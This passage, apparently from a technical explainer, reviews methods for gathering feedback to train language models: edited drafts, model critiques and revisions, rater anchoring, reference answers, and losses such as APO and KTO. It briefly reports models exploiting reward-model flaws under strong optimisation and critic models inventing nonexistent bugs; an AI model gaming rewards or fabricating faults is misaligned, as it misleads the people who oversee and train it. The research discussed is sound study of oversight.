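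The reward model's accuracy varied widely around the average. It was right 99.8% of the time on a set that paired human with AI writing, 67.3% when both texts were human, and 51.0%, close to chance, on chatbot answers judged by the public. A program designed only to detect AI text scored 100% on the first set. The reward model may therefore have learned partly to spot the habits of AI prose that the editors removed, which is useful but doesn't cover everything that makes writing good.

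### Traces of the draft

If editors keep whatever isn't worth changing, their final texts should resemble the drafts they were given. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians who used more than a tenth of a model's draft kept about 86% of its wording. Replies that clinicians started from a blank page shared about 16% with the draft. This comparison exaggerates the draft's influence, because clinicians could choose the blank page when the draft was poor. In an example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, a physician kept the first paragraph unchanged and added details about the patient to the second.

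Editors sometimes keep much less of a draft. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) describes a professional who completed a business form from a system's draft. Only 20.5% of the person's answer text also appeared in the draft, and most of that shared text was technical description. None of the draft's pricing answers survived; the system had left placeholders for prices, which the person had to fill in. The paper still does not use the final document as a gold answer, because that would inflate the system's score. It calls the document "a post-edit rather than independent truth".

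Comparing edited drafts with text written from scratch is a better way to tell whether a draft held the editor back than looking at shared wording alone, since the editor may have kept sentences because they were good. *Post-editese* made such comparisons in three datasets covering five translation directions. Corrected machine translations were simpler, more standardised and closer to the language of the original than translations from scratch, which is one reason why a corrected translation may not be a neutral baseline. But the draft can shape the translation without making it worse, as the paper also cites research that found corrected translations to be as good as those from scratch, or better.

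Poor drafts are riskier. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) cites translation research in which correcting a bad draft sometimes took more effort than starting again. Even so, editors may make only light changes to flawed text that they ought to rewrite.

One remedy is to offer several drafts, so the editor is more likely to start near a good answer. Some of the marketing writers surveyed in *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025) asked a chatbot for several versions and combined parts of them. Across the survey's 36 responses, 58% of the drafts needed minor edits or none. But the writers had exchanged up to 18 messages with the chatbot, and asking for a change takes less effort than typing it. Some of their changes may already have been in the draft, so the final edits may record only a small part of what they wanted. Reading more drafts also takes time. In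 the patient-message study, clinicians who used the draft wrote faster, but the extra reading took up the time they saved.

Developers can also add text written from scratch to the training data. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that their reward model, trained only on edited AI paragraphs, had not learned to reward the best human writing. They added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors and 80 by other trained writers, then trained it again. The new model gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9 out of 10, compared with 4.8 to 6.6 for language models given short prompts. These scores aren't independent proof that the authors wrote better, because the researchers had assigned every award-winning paragraph a 10 in training and had taken the five authors from the same collection as the test passages. But they do show that the edits alone didn't cover the full range of quality.

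To measure how much starting from a draft worsens an editor's final answer, a developer could randomly assign writers to edit a draft or answer the same prompt from a blank page. Both groups would get the same amount of time, and other people would compare the results without knowing which were edited. If these raters often prefer the answers written from a blank page, the developer should still trust the edits as evidence of what was wrong with the drafts, but shouldn't use the edited texts as gold answers.

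## Critiques and revisions

Language models can also edit answers. A model answers a question, then the same model or another one writes a *critique* describing the answer's faults and a *revision* that corrects them. A person or a language-model judge can then compare the revision with the original, and a developer can train on the result.

A critique of Answer B to the bread question might point out that bread goes stale in a sealed bag too, so drying can't be the main cause. If the revision corrects the cause but drops the advice about the freezer, the rater could easily overlook the missing advice. The critique has already drawn the rater's attention to the cause, where the revision is better, and seeing the original beside the revision makes the correction stand out even more.

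### When only one answer gets a critique

A critique *informs* raters if they check the criticism and find it true, but *anchors* them if their judgment moves towards the critic's opinion whether or not the criticism is sound. Raters may also stop looking for faults that the critique doesn't mention.

Even a true critique can bias a comparison if it covers only one of the answers. Suppose a rater thinks answers A and B are equally good apart from one fault each. The rater notices A's lack of storage advice half the time and then deducts three points. The rater notices B's mistake about the cause only a quarter of the time, but then deducts four points. A critique ensures that the rater notices the fault it describes.

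| Critique shown | Average deduction from A | Average deduction from B | Winner on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1 | B |
| Of A only | 3 | 1 | B |
| Of B only | 1.5 | 4 | A |
| Of both | 3 | 4 | A |

The rater correctly weighs every fault they notice, so this isn't anchoring. The winner still depends on which answer is critiqued. If only B is critiqued, A rightly wins, but by 2.5 points instead of one.

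### More flaws found in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), an early OpenAI study, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to criticise summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Contractors listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either unaided or while seeing up to eight of the model's critiques. They could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it. Some summaries came from the same model, some from people doing their best, and some from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw.

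When contractors saw critiques, they found about 50% more flaws in about the same time. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without critiques, and their average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of seven.

Contractors found flaws deliberately hidden in summaries 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without them. The people who had hidden the flaws also checked the contractors' other complaints, and accepted 71% of those made with critiques and 73% of those made without. Valid complaints rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary with critiques, but the acceptance rates imply that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39. The critiques therefore helped contractors find real flaws but did not make them better at rejecting false ones.

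Assisted contractors edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they adopted. The number they adopted roughly matched the number of flaws that unassisted contractors found, which suggests that they wrote only about half as many critiques of their own as unassisted contractors did. They may have searched less, or they may not have needed to write down flaws the model had already listed.

Saunders and colleagues first tried using critiques to help people choose between answers, which is closer to the judgments that reward models learn from. They measured accuracy against the combined choices of five unassisted people. Critiques written by humans improved accuracy significantly, but the small improvement from the model's critiques could have been noise, and the researchers abandoned the experiment. Their standard may have hidden some of the benefit, since a choice based on a flaw that a critique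 revealed would be marked wrong if most of the five people had missed that flaw.

Critiques can also only point out flaws that the critic can put into words. When the researchers tried to pick the better of two summaries, relying on the model's direct judgment worked better than choosing the summary whose critique people considered less severe.

### Critics of code, and bugs that don't exist

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the training of CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family that comments on code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and wrote a description of each bug. They then rated critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned from their ratings through reinforcement learning.

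CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters who didn't know the source of each critique preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human's in 63% of comparisons.

CriticGPT also reported more trivial problems and more bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. To see whether people could filter out the invented bugs, the researchers had contractors start from CriticGPT's comments and keep, delete, edit or add to them. The resulting reviews were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and much more comprehensive than those of unaided people. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's reviews but more than those of unaided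 people.

McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one rater had marked "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique available. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

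This comparison doesn't show how much the critiques helped. CriticGPT may have selected answers that were already worse, and its critiques may have informed the reviewers, anchored them, or both. Giving the same flagged answers to other reviewers without the critiques would at least separate the effect of selection from the effect of reading a critique.

Contractors who compared two critiques agreed more often when they had a description of a known bug, which served as a kind of gold answer. But one version of CriticGPT learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A developer who uses known bugs as the standard therefore needs a varied set of them.

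*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives clearer evidence that critiques direct attention. In the experiment, 29 developers wrote 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems. They worked without help, with a review by GPT-4, or with a review that identified every planted problem, which the researchers presented as automatically generated.

Developers kept 89% of the problems that GPT-4 reported. Those who had a review mostly commented on the parts of the code it mentioned, while unaided developers commented on widely different parts. GPT-4's reviews helped developers find more minor problems but no more serious ones. Even the review that listed every planted problem saved no time, because developers still had to check each comment.

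Language-model judges may also report more nonexistent faults when they have to write a critique. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, measured how often they rejected correct programs. With carefully checked labels, the rate was 3.7% when the prompt asked only for a verdict and 5.9% when it also asked for an explanation and a fix. An earlier study reported a much larger problem, but its code for checking programs never ran the tests in one benchmark, so some of the rejections it counted as false may have been correct.

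### Separating information from anchoring

Researchers could test for anchoring by giving raters plausible but false critiques of sound answers. If critiques affect scores only by giving raters information, raters who check them should dismiss the false ones and leave their scores unchanged. Providing critiques of both answers would prevent the imbalance in the bread example. Hiding which answer is the revision and shuffling the order would stop raters from rewarding an answer just because they know it was corrected.

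None of the studies of critique-assisted raters described here planted false critiques, so the closest substitute is to compare cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. Jain and colleagues did this in their fact-checking study, where the AI's evidence helped raters without misleading them. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy from 79% to 86% when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, raters who saw them were significantly less accurate than unaided raters.

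It may be too simple to say that evidence informs raters and a verdict anchors them, although the pattern fits that idea. Showing raters the overall verdict alone did no significant harm. The harm appeared when they also saw the AI's reasoning or its confidence, so a persuasive argument may matter more than seeing an answer first.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar comparison on 122 items where the AI had little confidence. People adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on items where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. Since accuracy didn't fall on the items the AI got wrong, many of the people who adopted a wrong suggestion would probably have been wrong without it, which makes the 61% figure weaker evidence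 of strong anchoring than it seems.

McAleese and colleagues showed contractors two solutions to a hard programming problem, only one of which passed the tests, along with a critique of each. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and couldn't run the code. The critiques didn't significantly improve their choices. The researchers suspect that an early version of their critic couldn't find the bugs, so a better critic might have helped.

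Jain and colleagues gave raters one argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. These raters did no worse than unaided raters when the AI's own verdict was wrong, but no better when it was right. They may have ignored both arguments. A balanced pair of critiques can therefore remove a bias without giving the rater useful information.

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether people find it easier to judge critiques than answers. Their 32 participants worked on multiple-choice questions in stages. In the first stage, they answered alone. In the second, each participant read two people's answers, wrote a critique comparing them and chose an answer. In the third, each read two answers and two of these critiques before choosing.

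Accuracy in mathematics rose from 66% in the first stage to 83% in the second and 91% in the third. If people in the third stage had always picked the most common choice among the answers and critiques they read, their accuracy would have been 81%, so they weren't just following the majority. But each stage also built on more work than the last. When the researchers took a majority vote among second-stage critiques, using the same total effort as the third stage, accuracy in mathematics was 87%. On the other four tasks, this vote came within three percentage points of third-stage accuracy. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from collecting more opinions rather than from reading critiques.

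The third stage also made people more confident. When a small AI model wrote the answers and critiques for harder mathematics questions, average confidence rose from 2.6 to 3.2 out of five between the second and third stages, while accuracy rose only from 53% to 56%. Developers therefore shouldn't use raters' confidence to decide whether critiques have helped.

An accurate critique can still give a misleading picture of the critic's overall opinion. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), an AI read four reviewers' written critiques of a conference paper and inferred ratings of 6, 8, 6 and 8, but the reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. The 2026 paper does not resolve how to make AI critiques detailed enough to help without anchoring the people who read them.

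### Models that revise their own answers

Developers can also train a model on revisions. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used this method at Anthropic to make a model less harmful without human labels for harm. They gave the model a request that invited a harmful answer, then asked it to criticise and revise its answer according to a written principle. For example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends a hacking app. The model then criticises its answer as an invasion of privacy and revises it to advise against hacking.

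The researchers repeated this up to four times for each request, drawing at random from 16 principles. They then fine-tuned a model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers. For the next stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two new answers to each request, and another model chose the less harmful one. The researchers used these pairs as preference data, rather than pairing each original with its revision.

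By the researchers' automatic scores, each round of revision made answers less harmful but also less helpful. The critiques covered only harm, so a rater might miss the unmentioned loss of helpfulness. A reward model scored each answer separately, so no rater saw a revision and its original side by side.

The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. For larger models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well. An improved revision is therefore poor evidence that the critique was correct.

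Saunders and colleagues compared revisions with their originals. Revisions by larger models beat the original summaries more often than not, while those by small models were little or no better. Revising with a critique worked better than revising without one only when the researchers generated several critiques and kept the one the model rated most helpful. Writing eight new summaries and keeping the best worked about as well, so starting from the original had no clear advantage.

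### Pairing a revision with its original

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, trained a model directly on such pairs. In their method, CLAIR, the model being trained writes an answer and a stronger model makes small improvements to it. The revision is used as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. As with human edits, this is meant to leave fewer irrelevant differences between the two answers.

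The researchers also changed the loss. Ordinary DPO uses only the difference between the preferred answer's score, r_w, and the rejected answer's, r_l. Both start at zero and rise as the answer becomes more likely. If σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the losses for one pair are

- DPO: −log σ(r_w − r_l)
- APO-zero: −σ(r_w) + σ(r_l)
- APO-down: σ(r_w) − σ(r_w − r_l)

In anchored preference optimisation (APO), "anchored" means that the loss controls how each answer's probability changes from its starting point. This is unrelated to psychological anchoring. The table compares two possible results of training, and a lower loss is better.

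| Result of training | r_w | r_l | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more likely, rejected answer less likely | 1 | −1 | 0.13 | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| Both less likely, rejected answer most of all | −1 | −3 | 0.13 | −0.22 | −0.61 |

DPO gives both results the same loss because the scores differ by two in each case. APO-zero favours the first result and APO-down the second.

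Whether APO-down or APO-zero works better depends on how good the model already is. Suppose the preferred answer deserves eight out of ten, the rejected one six, and the model usually writes answers worth nine. The preference is correct, but making the preferred answer more likely would make the model worse. APO-down suits this case because it makes both answers less likely. If the model usually writes answers worth six, APO-zero is the better choice. A developer can't tell which case applies by comparing the two answers only with each other, and must also compare them with the model's current output.

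D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B with four sets of preference pairs based on the same 32,000 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo revised the model's answers for the CLAIR pairs. The table shows the largest percentage-point gain across 18 checkpoints on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers.

| Preference pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer and its revision (CLAIR) | 0.55 | 7.65 | −1.05 |
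| Two of the model's own answers, ranked by a judge | 4.00 | 4.65 | 3.65 |
| Other models' answers, ranked by a judge | 1.10 | 0.80 | 2.70 |
| The model's answer and a new one by GPT-4 Turbo | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 |

Revision pairs gave the largest gain, but only with APO-zero. With DPO, they did much worse than pairs of the model's own answers. APO-down worked best on pairs of other models' answers, as the theory predicts, because weaker models had written about 80% of the preferred answers.

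The last row helps explain why revisions worked. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred answers in both the first and last rows, but only the CLAIR answers stayed close to the originals. Training the model only to imitate the new GPT-4 Turbo answers raised its score by up to 2.45 points, so the answers themselves were useful. The harm probably came from training on irrelevant differences between them and the model's answers.

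The gains of 7.65 points for revisions and 4.65 for pairs of the model's own answers make the advantage of revisions look more certain than it is. Picking the best of 18 checkpoints by their benchmark scores exaggerates every gain. On a later version of the benchmark, the best gains were 5.95 points for revisions and 5.35 for pairs of the model's own answers. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers, those pairs gave the larger gain, 7.63 points against 5.08 for revisions.

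Turning an original into its revision took an average of 1,108 single-character edits, nearly as many as the 1,258 needed to turn one of the model's own answers into another. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo corrected the number of Paris restaurants in a table from two to three, but also added a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". The method counts the whole revision as better without asking a judge to compare it with the original. Developers could check this by having people compare a sample of the pairs in random order, without labels or critiques. They could then remove the kinds of revision that often lose.

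## Rewards measured from a reference answer

A comparison can show that one answer is better than another without showing whether either is good. Developers can get around this by choosing one *reference answer* for each prompt and comparing every other answer with it. The reference answer might come from a person, another model or an earlier version of the model being trained.

### Why comparisons leave the zero open

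The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x, and add a constant c(x) to the score of every answer to that prompt. The difference between answers a and b becomes

(r(x, b) + c(x)) − (r(x, a) + c(x)) = r(x, b) − r(x, a)

The constant cancels, so the predicted comparisons and the training penalty don't change. It can also differ from prompt to prompt, because raters compare two answers about bread or two about eggs, but never an answer about bread with one about eggs. Each prompt's scale therefore has its own undetermined zero.

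Adding c(x) often does no harm, because it raises the expected reward of every policy by the same amount and so doesn't change which policy is best. The zero point matters when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example to pick the best answers in a large dataset, or applies a cut-off or a curve to the scores.

Suppose a reward model scores answers to the bread question three points too high and answers to "How long should I boil an egg?" two points too low. Subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt can correct both errors.

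| Answer | True quality | Reward model's score | Score minus the reference's, if both references have quality 5 | Score minus the reference's, if the egg reference has quality 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread A | 6 | 9 | +1 | +1 |
| Bread B | 4 | 7 | −1 | −1 |
| Egg C | 7 | 5 | +2 | −2 |
| Egg D | 5 | 3 | 0 | −4 |

The raw scores rank both bread answers above both egg answers, although C is the best of the four. When the references are equally good, subtracting each reference's score from the scores of its answers puts all four in the right order. A developer could get the same numbers from raters who compare each answer with its reference, since a score of +1 means the answer wins 73% of the time and 0 means it wins half the time.

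In the last column, the egg reference is excellent and the bread reference is still mediocre, so the order is wrong again. Subtraction removes c(x), but the result then depends on how good the reference is.

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how much subtracting reference scores can worsen the selection of answers. They used six reward models to pick the top 30% of answers from a pool covering 378 prompts. People had rated the answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. With raw scores, the chosen answers had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. When the researchers subtracted, for each prompt, the average score of twelve reference answers written by two small models, the ranking within each prompt stayed the same, but the average rating of the chosen answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points, depending on the reward model. The size of the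 drop also depended on which models wrote the reference answers.

Some prompts in the pool had better answers than others, and the raw scores partly reflected this. The reference writers probably did well on many of the same prompts, so subtracting the reference scores removed useful information. The reward models had evidently learned something about how answer quality compares across prompts, even though pairwise training doesn't require it.

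Ratings can set the zero point of a reward scale more directly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one reward model to match both the average rating for each prompt and the rating differences between answers to that prompt, and another to match only the differences. The first model chose answers rated 0.118 points higher than the second's, even though it was slightly less accurate at ranking answers to the same prompt (75.3% versus 76.1%).

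### OpenAI's reference summaries

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an early OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, used the short summaries that posters had added to their own posts as references. Raters first wrote down what they understood from each summary without seeing the post. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which of two summaries was better and how confident they were.

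A reference summary was one of the two options in 28,242 of the roughly 64,700 comparisons used for the final reward models, or about 44%. The other comparisons were between two model summaries. Raters judged each summary, including the reference, by how well it conveyed the post rather than how closely it matched a gold answer.

After training the reward model, the researchers subtracted the same number from every score so that the reference summaries averaged zero. The reference for any one post can still score above or below zero. Suppose one post's reference scores +2 and another's scores −2. A model summary that scores +1 would beat the reference only 27% of the time on the first post, but 95% of the time on the second. A positive reward therefore doesn't mean that a summary is better than the reference for its own post.

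The researchers also measured how often raters preferred a model's summary to the human-written reference. Raters preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human feedback, 61% of the time. They preferred those from a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the references, 43% of the time. For a feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters, the rate was about 65% after the researchers adjusted for its longer summaries.

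Summaries could overtake the references, but a higher reward didn't always mean a better summary. In an experiment with an earlier reward model, light optimisation improved the summaries. With much stronger optimisation, the predicted preference for the summaries kept rising, but raters preferred them to the references less often.

The project also shows how poor a reference can be. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, raters gave the reference summaries an average score of 5.54 out of 7, and the first three sentences of each article 6.23. The opening sentences were longer, but they still scored 5.68 after adjusting for length. The references were highlights from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 cases in which raters strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of them the reference left out a key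 point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article.

### A reference point inside the loss

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) puts a reference point into the training loss instead of on the rater's screen. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory and designed it to learn from answers marked simply as good or bad. For each answer y, let

r(y) = log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

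which is DPO's score without its constant β. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely than it was under the original model. With σ as in the APO losses, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, the answer's value is

- λ_D × σ(β × (r(y) − z₀)) if people marked it good
- λ_U × σ(β × (z₀ − r(y))) if people marked it bad

The loss is λ_D or λ_U minus this value, so training makes good answers more likely relative to the reference point z₀ and bad ones less likely. The constant β controls how quickly the curve flattens. With β = 0.1, λ_D = 1 and z₀ = 5, the value of a good answer is 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 when r(y) is 5, 15, 25 and 35, so each step brings a smaller gain. If z₀ also rose by ten at each step, the value would stay at 0.50.

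In theory, z₀ is the average of r over all the answers the current model might give to the prompt, which measures how far the model has moved from the original. Sampling those answers during training would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate z₀ from mismatched pairs. They pair each prompt in a batch with the next prompt's answer, so the bread question might get the egg answer. They then average r over these pairs and replace a negative average with zero. They avoid the correct pairs because people have often chosen those answers for being unusually good or bad. In practice, every prompt in the batch shares this one estimate instead of having its own zero.

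The researchers trained the Zephyr model on the same preference data with different methods and tested it on math problems (GSM8K) and varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

| Training method | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the initial fine-tuning | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, default settings | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO with z₀ fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with double weight on good answers | 43.0 | 45.3 |
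| KTO with half weight on good answers | 47.0 | 30.5 |

KTO did much better than DPO on both tests but worse on a multilingual question-answering test (31.2 compared with 36.5). Without the estimated reference point, KTO's lead over DPO shrank, but by less than half. In a separate human evaluation of Mistral 7B, raters preferred the KTO model's answer to one from the dataset in 72.9% of 214 comparisons, compared with 62.1% for DPO.

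These results don't show that KTO captures how raters think. Raters never see z₀, which depends on the model's probabilities and not on any answer they have read. In most of the experiments, the researchers made the labels by splitting preference pairs and marking the preferred answer good and the other bad, so a rater may have found an answer acceptable even though it was marked bad.

KTO also drops much of the original psychology. The researchers replaced Tversky and Kahneman's curve with σ because the original made training numerically unstable, and they set both λ_D and λ_U to 1 by default, which removes loss aversion. The setting closest to a loss aversion of 2 is in the last row of the table, which gives bad answers twice the weight of good ones and has by far the worst score on BIG-Bench Hard. The researchers generally recommend giving good answers as much total weight as bad ones,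 or up to 50% more. They suggest giving more total weight to bad answers for tasks such as preventing toxic answers, where avoiding bad outputs matters more.

Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that their estimate resembles a person's reference point because the two are biased in a similar way. People can't consider every answer a model might give, so they probably give too much weight to the ones they have recently judged, and the estimate similarly relies on a small batch. But a training batch doesn't record what any particular rater has just read.

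The researchers accept that the value curve for gambles is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text", and they leave open which curve and reference point would describe those judgments. KTO therefore uses the shape of prospect theory's curve without modelling the rater's actual reference point. The researchers also give a less psychological explanation that may account for KTO's success. The curve is nearly flat far from z₀, so answers whose labels strongly conflict with the model's current behaviour have little effect on training, and many of those labels may be mistakes.

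Pairwise data alone can't reveal a rater's reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that if the reference point z₀ stays fixed, adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes the value of each answer but not the predicted preferences. Two raters could therefore make identical choices even if one was delighted with both answers and the other was disappointed by both.

### Beating a fixed reference

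Some newer methods reward a model directly for beating a reference. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, ByteDance, 2025) sets the reward to the probability that the model's answer is better than a fixed "ground-truth" answer. The reward model estimates this probability twice, once with the answers in each order, and averages the results, so an answer identical to the reference gets exactly 0.5.

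This reward levels off once the model's answer scores well above the reference. Increasing the answer's lead in Bradley-Terry score from one point to two raises the reward from 0.73 to 0.88, while going from four points to five raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99. Xu and colleagues see this as a benefit, because it focuses training on prompts the model doesn't yet answer well and reduces the reward for exploiting flaws in the reward model. But it also makes the quality of the reference more important. If the reference for a prompt is poor, even a mediocre answer can soon earn close to the maximum reward, and training then does little to improve it.

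A reward that records only wins and losses stops distinguishing between answers more abruptly. If a model beats the reference 95% of the time, all the answers will win in about two-thirds of batches of eight, and the reward can't be used to tell which answer in those batches was best. A reference that is too strong causes the same problem with losses.

In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) tested references of different strengths while training a 7-billion-parameter model to write long texts. A language-model judge gave each text 1 for beating the reference, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for losing. The scores below are from WritingBench, a benchmark marked by a different judge.

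| Source of the fixed references | Score after training |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| The best available answer to each prompt | 82.51 |

The model scored 83.71 before this training, so the strongest references made it worse. Lei and colleagues explain that it beat them too rarely at the start to learn from its successes. They also report that when its own answers were the references, it soon surpassed them, after which the reward saturated and progress stopped. This seems to have done little harm, though, because the final score is only 0.18 points below the best result, less than the variation between repeated evaluations of the best model.

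### Moving the reference

Lei and colleagues' main method replaces a reference answer once the model beats it. For each prompt, they rank answers from the starting model and four stronger models, then train against them in order from weakest to strongest. Across three writing benchmarks, the model averaged 82.17 before training and 84.49 after training with this method. It averaged 83.83 when the researchers instead split the data into two levels of difficulty in advance, and 83.41 with no schedule.

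The moving reference scored 0.66 points higher than the schedule set in advance, but that lead isn't much larger than the spread between repeated runs, which was 0.37 for one and 0.54 for the other. The rule for changing references is also crude. A single win is enough to move the reference up, it never moves back down, and the judge agrees with people only about 75% of the time, so some promotions will be mistakes. The researchers partly offset this by always showing the model's text second. Such judges tend to favour whatever comes first, so the model usually needs to be somewhat better than the reference to win.

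*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) found a similar advantage when the reference is a model in the reward formula rather than an answer. With the current policy as the reference instead of the starting model, average accuracy on mathematics tests rose from 15.2% to 16.7% for one small model and from 3.8% to 4.8% for another.

A developer can also take the reference from the model's latest answers. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) have the model write several answers to a prompt and pick one at random as the temporary reference. Answers that beat it get +1 and the rest get −1. The reference improves along with the model, so the model doesn't outgrow it. A batch of eight answers needs seven comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. *Open Rubric System* (2026) adapts the method for judges that write a new set of criteria for each pair, and *Reasoning over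 mathematical objects* (2026) argues that sharing one reference gives more consistent rewards than comparing random pairs.

A random reference makes each update noisy. If the reference happens to be the second-best of eight answers, the third-best gets −1, just like the worst, and a weak reference can likewise give a poor answer the same +1 as the best. Better answers still get +1 more often over many draws.

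Judges seem to give a more useful signal when they compare answers from the same batch. In *MatrixReward* (2026), models trained on such comparisons averaged 63.02 across four benchmarks. The average was 57.86 when the judge scored each answer alone, with the rest of the method unchanged.

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) proves that training on comparisons between a policy's own samples amounts to raising its win rate against a frozen copy of itself, and that this can lower the average reward. Suppose one way of answering always earns 1 point, while another earns 0 points 90% of the time and 20 points otherwise. The first wins 90% of comparisons, so training favours it, although the second averages 2 points.

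Other methods use several references at once. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a reward equal to the share of a fixed set of reference answers that an output beats. This separates outputs more finely than a single reference can, but every output that beats the whole set gets the same reward. *RankBuffer* (2026) keeps a ranked list of earlier answers for each prompt and extends it as the model improves. In its tests, it beat every method that scored answers separately and nearly matched the best ranking method with much less judging. The older answers also provide a common comparison between early and late rounds of training, which a reference from the latest batch can't do.

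### Shortfalls that count double

Moving a reference can restore the training signal, but it doesn't correct a bias in how raters compare answers with the reference. If raters weigh shortfalls more heavily than gains, as in Tversky and Kahneman's 1991 model, the reward model will learn the same weighting.

Suppose raters compare two summaries with a reference. Summary P is three points better than the reference on coverage but two points worse on clarity. Summary Q is half a point better on coverage and otherwise equal. If raters weight gains and shortfalls equally, P scores +1 and beats the reference 73% of the time, while Q scores +0.5 and wins 62% of the time. If they count shortfalls double, P drops to −1 and wins only 27% of the time, while Q's score doesn't change. A reward model that fits these verdicts will score Q 1.5 points above P. The policy will then learn to avoid falling short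 of the reference on anything, even when accepting a shortfall would make the summary better overall.

Resetting the zero can't fix this, because P has lost two points and Q has lost none. The reward model may still fit the data well. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that Bradley-Terry scores can perfectly represent a systematic default, such as a preference for concise answers or familiar formats, even when it reverses the choice people would make after careful thought. KTO's weights don't remove the bias, since they apply only after people have judged the answers. Setting λ_U above λ_D to imitate loss aversion could count the same shortfall twice.

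A weak reference reduces the risk of loss aversion, because an output that beats it on every attribute has no shortfalls for people to exaggerate. But the model will also surpass a weak reference sooner, after which a reward for beating it carries little information. A stronger reference keeps the reward informative for longer but increases the risk of loss aversion.

The bias may be small, since consumers showed less loss aversion when the reference point came from outside their memory. Many of the newer methods also use language-model judges, which may not share the bias unless they learned it from human data. To measure it in people, a developer could write two equally good references for each prompt, one accurate but hard to read and the other clear but less precise. The developer would randomly assign raters to compare the same outputs with one type of reference, then train a separate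 reward model on each group's judgments. If the model from the accurate-reference group scores accurate outputs higher and the other model scores clear outputs higher, the choice of reference has changed what the policy will learn.

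## One fixed opponent for every model

A benchmark can rank models by how often each one beats the same opponent, much as a training method can reward answers for beating a fixed reference. Both methods give little information when nearly every model or answer wins, or when nearly every one loses.

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are well-known benchmarks of this kind. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and compares each model's answers with those of an early version of GPT-4 Turbo. Arena-Hard-v2.0 has 500 difficult questions from real users and 250 creative writing prompts. Both benchmarks use a language model as the judge.

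### What one opponent saves, and what it assumes

A round robin compares every pair of models, which takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons per prompt for N models. Comparing each model with one outside opponent takes N. For 100 models, that is 4,950 comparisons per prompt in a round robin and 100 with a fixed opponent. Adding a 101st model takes 100 more comparisons per prompt in the round robin, but only one more with the fixed opponent.

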